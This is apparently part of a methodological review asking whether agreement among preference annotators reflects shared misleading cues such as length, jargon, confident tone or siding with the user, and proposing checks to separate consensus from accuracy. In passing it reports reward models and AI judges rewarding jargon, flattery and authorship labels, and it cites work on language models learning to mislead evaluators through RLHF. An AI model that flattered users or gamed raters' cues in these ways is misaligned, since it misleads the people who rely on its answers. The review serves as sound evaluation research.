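A reward model can have a strong bias even if annotators have only a weak one. In the 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. If annotators followed jargon at that rate and otherwise chose independently, their agreement would rise from 50% to only 50.4%. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs edited for jargon, and they did equally badly on vagueness.

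Jargon may be a partly valid cue in ordinary data, because answers with technical terms may also have better content. Annotators would then choose those answers for their content, while the model learns to reward the terms. Annotators were less drawn to jargon in the edited pairs, where the content was supposed to stay the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the edits made the jargon more noticeable.

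The researchers also trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. The extra training data therefore partly corrected the reward models' biases, and those biases are weak evidence that annotators share them to the same degree.

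### Beliefs about who wrote the text

Annotators' judgements can also depend on information outside the text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They paired 30 of its passages, in English translation, with versions by GPT-4. Each of 556 participants compared five pairs and chose the passage that better matched a named style. Some participants saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and others saw reversed labels.

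| Labels | Participants choosing GPT-4's text | AI models choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels made participants choose GPT-4's text 13.7 percentage points more often. The texts had not changed, so the labels must have caused the shift. Across the two labelled conditions, participants chose the text with the human label about 57% of the time. By the formula, the label alone would raise agreement between two participants from 50% to about 51%. Even for the style with the largest shift (33 points), agreement would rise only to about 55%.

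Some of the shift may reflect respect for a famous author, because the human label named Queneau while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral labels and found a similar bias, but only in AI models.

One style was the lipogram, which must avoid a particular letter, here "e", so anyone could check whether a text followed the rule. The published translation did, while GPT-4's version contained nine e's. With correct labels, 12 of 31 participants chose GPT-4's text, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human-written. The drop of 20.5 percentage points has an approximate 95% interval from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 1, so the label may have had no effect. There is no sign that it made people overlook the broken rule.

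AI models did the opposite, choosing the text that broke the rule in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and 23 of 36 with reversed labels. This is a clearer case of a misleading cue, but it comes from one item and concerns automated judges.

Authorship labels probably matter little in most preference annotation, where annotators compare two AI answers without learning which system wrote them. They matter more in studies that tell raters which texts were written by humans and which by AI.

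### Do annotators notice the same words?

Annotators who share a cue might look at the same parts of an answer. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, using 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. They blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. There were 300 annotators, and three judged each pair.

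Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was .25. Annotators chose the left and right answers about equally often, so two of them agreed on about 62% of pairs. They could have followed any single cue, such as length, on at most about 75% of the pairs, according to the maximum derived above.

To measure shared attention, de Langis and colleagues divided the number of words that both annotators focused on by the number that at least one of them did. This ratio averaged .16 for annotators who agreed and .13 for those who disagreed. If each person focused on 50 words, annotators who agreed would have about 14 in common, compared with 12 for those who disagreed. The p-value for the difference was .021, which they describe as only approaching significance because they made several comparisons.

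Even this small difference may be due to answer length. Short answers have fewer words to focus on, which raises overlap, and they may also be easier to agree about. The three comparisons between annotators of the same pair are also not independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

The two groups differed more clearly in other reading habits. People who agreed were more likely to have returned to a section they had already read. People who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and switched between the answers more often. These differences probably reflect how difficult the choice was. They don't show whether the annotators chose correctly, because the study had no criterion for correctness.

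The study does suggest one way annotators could make the same mistake without sharing a cue. Annotators skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected. If a long answer has a serious error in its last sentence, several annotators may miss it and agree on the wrong choice.

### Does any study meet all three requirements?

| Study and cue | Do annotators share the cue? | Does it make them agree? | Does it fail to track the criterion? |
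|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, confident tone | Probably, going by group averages | Unknown, as the agreement figures cover other answers | Yes, by the researchers' own checks |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, lists | Yes | Probably | Unknown, with no separate criterion |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, padding, jargon, flattery and vagueness | Little sign of it, though models have strong biases | Unknown | Unknown, with no separate criterion |
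| Shaib and colleagues, wordiness | Partly | No, agreement was near zero | Unknown, with no separate criterion |
| Haverals and Martin, authorship labels | Yes, on average | Very little | Checkable for the lipogram, where people did not follow the label |
| de Langis and colleagues, words read | Slight overlap, with no particular cue identified | Unclear | Unknown, with no criterion |

None of these studies measured both agreement and accuracy on the same items, as Rule and colleagues did with 46 faces. The evidence for consensual inaccuracy is therefore weaker in preference labels than in judgments of faces, although the idea is plausible and annotators clearly respond to some superficial features.

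The missing evidence on tone may be fairly easy to get, because Hosking and colleagues have made their data public. For any answers that both the researchers and several crowdworkers checked, someone could test whether the crowdworkers missed the same factual errors, and whether they did so more often when the answer sounded confident.

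## What checks can tell consensus from accuracy?

A check can tell consensus from accuracy if it would give different results for raters who share a misleading cue and raters who judge well. Agreement fails this test. The invented annotators in Group A choose the longer answer 90% of the time, and they agree with one another more than the annotators in Group B, who are more accurate. The most direct alternative is to compare labels with known answers or later outcomes. If neither is available, a team can vary the suspected cue, vary what annotators know, or compare judgements made in different ways.

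### Conflict items

A conflict item is one where the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. To test whether annotators prefer longer answers, a team collects pairs in which the longer answer is demonstrably wrong, mixes them into the annotators' ordinary work and reports accuracy on those pairs separately.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the longer answer is better | 90% | 75% |
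| Accuracy when the shorter answer is better (conflict items) | 10% | 75% |
| Accuracy on all pairs, if 40% are conflict items | 58% | 75% |
| Agreement between two annotators on conflict items | 82% | 62.5% |

A difference this large is easy to detect. With 40 conflict items, the margin of error is below 15 percentage points for either group. Smaller biases require much more data. Distinguishing 65% accuracy on conflict items from 75% on the others takes about 330 items of each kind. Verifying the answers takes the most work.

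A poor result shows that annotators rely on the cue, but the harm depends on how often the cue misleads them. If c is the share of conflict items in the ordinary data, Group A's accuracy is .9 − .8c, which is higher than Group B's if c is below about 19%. So the team also needs to estimate c from a random sample of ordinary pairs.

For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had an AI system write two long factual answers to each question, then planted errors in one of them. About 18% of the three annotators' labels were ties, and 76.83% of the rest favoured the answer without planted errors. The correct choice in each pair is known, but these pairs aren't conflict items because no cue was meant to favour the wrong choice. Planting the errors in the longer or more confident answer would make them conflict items.

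Existing preference data also contain conflict items. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people prefer answers that side with the user, which is a misleading cue when the user is wrong. It uses Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF data, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer sided with the user. The table shows how often the preferred answer sided with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it sided with the user less.

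| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for siding with the user shrinks or reverses when a moral claim is invalid rather than contested, as expected if annotators noticed the problem. In Chatbot Arena, this preference grows slightly. Voters there judge answers to their own questions, and many may therefore have made the invalid claim themselves.

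This is some evidence of a misleading cue in Chatbot Arena, but it doesn't show that several voters would make the same mistake about the same answer. The evidence also depends on the grader's view of which moral claims are invalid. The grader's verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

Conflict items can fail because they test only the cue the team thought of, and because annotators may be more careful when they suspect a test. Instructions can also hide a bias. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators chose between a correct but atypical picture and a typical but wrong one, and were told to judge only how well each matched the description. This is a good way to confirm that an item has a clear answer, but annotators who can ignore typicality when told what to judge may still rely on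 it in ordinary work.

### Following up outcomes

A team can run the code in an answer, or ask users weeks later whether the advice worked. If annotators share a misleading cue, the answers they prefer will work no better than the ones they reject, and may work worse.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares human approval with known correctness on questions and programming problems. When the researchers trained a model directly on correctness, it gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it convincingly, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A team that measured only approval would have missed most of the improvement.

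Running code takes little work once someone has written the tests, but the tests may miss errors, and they don't measure whether the code is readable or easy to maintain. Checking whether advice worked takes much more effort. The team has to assign answers to users at random, because people who choose one answer may differ from those who choose the other. Detecting a rise in success from 55% to 60% would take about 1,500 users for each type of answer.

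Many users will also drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of a chatbot service and reached only 439 (37%) about a year later. At that rate, the advice study would have to start with about 4,100 users per type of answer, and those who stayed might not be typical. Asking users whether the advice helped is also risky, since a confident tone may influence their answer. A more concrete question, such as whether the repaired device still works, is better.

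### Editing only the cue

Even when nobody knows which answer is better, a team can test whether labels follow a cue such as length. It can pad the shorter answer in a pair until it is the longer one, without adding information, and randomly assign annotators to see either the original or the edited pair. In a group that mostly chooses the longer answer, the share choosing that answer might rise, for example, from 10% to 90%, while in a group that ignores length it would not change.

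The team also needs to know how often labels differ without any edit. Two annotators from Group B disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so many of their labels would seem to flip even if the padding had no effect. In Group A, two annotators would disagree on 18% of pairs if both saw the same version, and on 82% if one of them saw the edited version.

A flip caused by the edit must be a mistake if the labels are supposed to measure correctness, but not necessarily if they measure what people like.

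*DynaCF* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise features such as formatting, length or tone, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. A preference counts as flipped if the reward model then scores the rewritten answer below the rejected one. If there is no valid rewrite, the method sets the pair's sensitivity to zero, so an untested pair looks the same as a stable one. A team that tests annotators this way should count untested pairs separately.

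Edited pairs take fairly little human effort, because an AI system can write them and a person only has to check them. The main danger is that the edit changes more than the cue or makes the cue unusually obvious, as may have happened in the pairs Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

### Matching pairs on the cue

Another check is to measure agreement only on pairs in which the two answers are about equal on the cue. On pairs of equal length, the annotators in Group A have no basis for choosing. If they guess, their agreement falls from 82% to 50%, while agreement in Group B stays at 62.5%. This check takes little extra work if several annotators have already labelled each pair, but it may leave very few pairs to analyze.

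*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows the value and limits of matching. The researchers audited EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watch a video and choose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. They trained simple models to predict these choices without using the video or the descriptions. The scores below are close to the percentage of correct predictions, and random guessing would score about 50.

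| What the model knew | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each description | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| Which AI system wrote each description | 65.5 | 63.6 |

When descriptions were matched on length, length no longer predicted people's choices, but the system that had written the description still did. Raters who still agree after matching could therefore be relying on another shared cue. Some systems may also write better descriptions, and Yang and colleagues accept that their results don't show that people's preferences are only about style.

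An earlier version of EmoPrefer contained 574 pairs on which three annotators agreed unanimously. Description length alone predicted these labels with a score of 79.7, and so did knowing which system wrote each description. Two systems wrote all the descriptions, and only one pair was close enough in length to count as matched, so nobody can tell whether annotators followed length, style or real quality. Yang and colleagues recommend using several annotators per pair, but annotators who share a shortcut would still agree, as may have happened with these pairs.

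Yang and colleagues also tested AI judges on 552 pairs where the human label went against the usual ranking of the two systems. The judges they had trained scored only 20 to 42, and the researchers concluded that these judges had a systematic bias towards certain styles. They may be right, but each label came from a single annotator, and selecting labels that go against the ranking also selects many of the mistaken ones. A perfect judge would disagree with those mistaken labels and score badly on them. The correct answers for these pairs therefore have to come from a source other than the labels being tested.

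Matched pairs may also be closer in quality, in which case even good annotators will agree less on them. If longer answers are better because they contain more information, matching removes a real difference in quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing training data by length lowered reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on questions where people favoured the longer answer.

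### Predicting labels from cues

A regression can measure several cues at once in labels that a team already has. A common version is

log odds of choosing the first answer = s₁ − s₂ + γ × (cue in first answer − cue in second answer),

where s₁ and s₂ are the general strengths of the AI systems that wrote the answers. A positive γ means that annotators tend to choose answers with more of the cue, after allowing for which system is better.

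However, a large γ only suggests that annotators are using the cue, and can't confirm it without a measure of quality. Annotators in Group B ignore length, but they choose the longer answer 55% of the time because it is better in 60% of pairs. A regression on length alone would give them a positive coefficient of about 0.2 in log odds. If the regression also included which answer was better, Group B's coefficient for length would fall to zero, while Group A's would stay at about 2.2.

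The regression is more informative when it separates the parts of a cue that should matter from those that shouldn't. *Search Arena* (2025) does this for citations in answers from AI search systems. Users favoured answers with more citations that supported the claims (γ = .29), but they favoured irrelevant citations almost as much (.27). In *SciArena* (2025), 102 researchers voted on answers to scientific questions. They favoured supporting citations (.155) and penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones (−.154), which suggests that at least some of them considered whether the sources fitted the claims.

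A regression's results can change with the variables it includes. *SciArena* reports a small positive coefficient for the number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of the same votes, excluding ties and controlling for the variety of sources and the amount of content unique to each answer. In their analysis, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The coefficient for length was positive in *SciArena* but indistinguishable from zero in their analysis.

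*OmniScientist* (2025) describes citation count as almost decisive in votes about a literature review, but it does not control for other differences in the same way. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), citation count no longer had a significant effect when both answers cited news sources. The quality of those sources had no significant effect either, while longer answers still did better. A team should try several reasonable sets of controls and be suspicious of any cue whose coefficient changes sign.

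### Giving some annotators more information

A team can give a random half of its annotators more time, a search engine or reliable sources, then compare their labels with those of the other half. If the annotators share a misleading cue, the extra help should shift labels mostly in one direction.

If good sources made every annotator right 95% of the time, the share of choices going to the longer answer would fall from 90% to 59% in Group A but rise from 55% to 59% in Group B. The team could see these changes without knowing the correct answer to any pair. It should look at the direction of the change rather than at agreement, which may hardly change even when accuracy improves, as in the experiment with longer videos of strangers.

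Some projects now give all their annotators extra information. On the platform introduced in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), people compare programs after seeing them run. For *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer and considered length or formatting only to break ties. This should make labels more accurate, but measuring how far a cue misleads people would also require a group that didn't see the extra information.

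More information doesn't always make preferences clearer. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), votes were within ten percentage points of an even split for 27 of 66 pairs of AI systems (41%) on BigCodeArena, compared with 17.6% of pairs on Chatbot Arena. Code that runs can still differ in readability or efficiency, and the systems may have been about equally good.

Randomly assigning the information is important. Annotators who agreed had more often reread parts of an answer, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign that deliberate review improves labels. But the annotators chose when to reread, so assigning extra reading time at random would be a much better test.

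The check takes longer than relabelling because it requires careful annotation. It can also introduce a new shared bias, since annotators who all read the same incorrect source will tend to make the same mistake.

### Comparing methods that don't share the cue

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. It treats the two as ends of a continuum because methods can be more or less independent. Two annotators who read the same answers on the same screen are using nearly the same method, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

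Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several traits by several methods. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when those share a method. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. The children's ratings of honesty had a reliability of .80. These ratings correlated at .74 with ratings of courtesy and .78 with ratings of "school drive", but at only .12 with honesty on the test. Campbell and Fiske saw "almost total invalidity". The test's reliability was only .38, but that still allowed a correlation with the ratings of up to about .55. The children seem to have rated their general impressions of one another.

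A team could do the same by having annotators rate both correctness and clarity, then measuring correctness by checking each claim against sources and clarity by testing what readers understood. If annotators' correctness ratings correlate more strongly with their own clarity ratings than with the fact-check results, a general impression is probably influencing both ratings. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that later statistical versions of this approach often have technical problems, so a simple table of correlations is a reasonable start.

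*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared overall judgements with sentence-by-sentence checks on four collections of AI-written summaries. People had labelled each summary as faithful or unfaithful to its source. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five AI judges checked every sentence. For all five judges, the human labels on two of the collections correlated better with the average of the sentence verdicts than with this strict rule. On the other two collections, this was true for three of the five judges.

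In one collection, 40% of the summaries labeled "faithful" had at least one sentence that all five AI judges faulted. A manual check of 28 of these sentences confirmed 22 errors. In another collection, only 2% of the "faithful" summaries had such a sentence. The human labels therefore seem to reflect overall impressions much more in some collections than in others. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an automated judge could match such labels better by being less strict.

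Using an AI judge doesn't guarantee an independent check. Yang and colleagues found that an AI judge that had never seen the EmoPrefer labels favoured the usual winner in 64% of the pairs where the annotator had not. External evidence can make an AI judge more independent. When Findeis and colleagues gave a simple AI judge a tool for checking facts on the web, it chose the answer without planted errors 81% of the time instead of 63%. A judge with more detailed instructions improved only from 78% to 80%.

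Checking annotators' ratings against a second measure of quality can take a lot of work because the team has to develop that measure. The check fails if both methods rely on the same misleading cue, and it can mislead if the second method measures something other than quality. Low agreement between annotators and a bad fact-checker doesn't mean the annotators are wrong.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

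Researchers can sometimes identify a minority that knows better by asking people both to vote and to predict how others will vote. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. Together, the two groups therefore predict more yes votes than there actually are.

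Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their idealised version, the votes and the voters' confidence are identical for both questions:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
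| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

On the Philadelphia question, yes voters predict 86% yes votes and no voters predict 71%, for a weighted average of 81%. The actual yes vote is lower, at 67%, so the method's answer is no. On the Columbia question, the predictions are 50% and 25%, for a weighted average of 42%. The actual yes vote is again 67%, which is higher than predicted, so the method's answer is yes. Since the votes and confidence are the same on both questions, no method that uses only those could get both right.

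Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the vote would be nearly even.

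The method works only if some raters have better information and people expect the better answer to receive fewer votes than it does. It would not help with Group A, where the raters who choose the shorter answer have no better information than the others. If all the raters know about the group's habit, they will predict that 90% will choose the longer answer, and neither answer will be surprisingly popular.

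The surprisingly popular method can also select a mistaken minority's answer. Suppose that 90% of people reject a conspiracy theory, but people predict on average that 95% will reject it. The theory is then more popular than predicted, so the method would select it.

For a choice between two answers, the method needs only one extra question per label. Rankings are harder, because five answers can be ranked in 120 ways and nobody can give a sensible prediction for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore asks people for only partial rankings and predictions.

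### What if experts share the cue?

Several of these checks use expert judgements, but experts may like long or confident answers too. If so, their labels will match those of ordinary annotators and seem to confirm them.

The researchers who rated answers in *SciArena* agreed with a second expert on 82% of the answers and repeated their own choices 94% of the time after at least two weeks. Their preferences were stable, but a stable, shared preference for longer answers would produce similar results. They may have relied on length less than the public does, since their coefficient for length was .141, compared with .25 on Chatbot Arena. However, Hou and colleagues found that length strongly predicted the choices of PhD annotators in a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons.

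An expert's label is therefore not accurate enough to serve as a criterion just because an expert gave it. A team should test its experts on conflict items too. It can also keep the cue from influencing them, for example by asking an expert to list the facts a correct answer must contain before seeing either answer. Someone else can then check both answers against the list. The list may still be wrong, but the length or confidence of an answer can't be the reason.

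Combining quality checks helps only if they catch different mistakes. *Play Favorites* (2025) tests annotators with deliberately damaged answers, compares some of their work with labels from a more experienced team, and reports that all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. The damaged answers should catch careless annotators, and the experienced team should catch some errors of judgement. But the experienced team had trained on the same guidelines, so a mistake in the guidelines could pass all three checks.

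### An order for a limited budget

A team that can't afford every check could start with those that use existing labels and spend more only where they find a problem:

1. Regress the existing labels on length, formatting, tone and similar features, and choose one or two suspects. Where pairs have several labels, also measure agreement on pairs matched for each suspect. This takes only an analyst's time. For code, run the answers as well, since this gives a criterion at little extra cost.
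2. Write about 40 conflict items for each suspect, and as many items on which the cue points to the right answer. Give them to experts as well as annotators, and ask everyone to predict how the others will choose.
3. For questions without a verifiable answer, edit the suspected cue in 100 or so pairs and compare the labels with those for the unedited pairs.
4. If annotators follow the cue, give a random half of them sources and more time on a random sample of ordinary pairs. The direction in which their labels move will indicate how much the cue distorts the real data.
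5. Build a second method of measurement, or follow up users, only for questions where a shared mistake could do serious harm, such as medical advice. Start with a small pilot to find out how many users drop out.

If money runs out after the second step, the team will at least know how accurate its annotators are when the most suspect cue points to the wrong answer.
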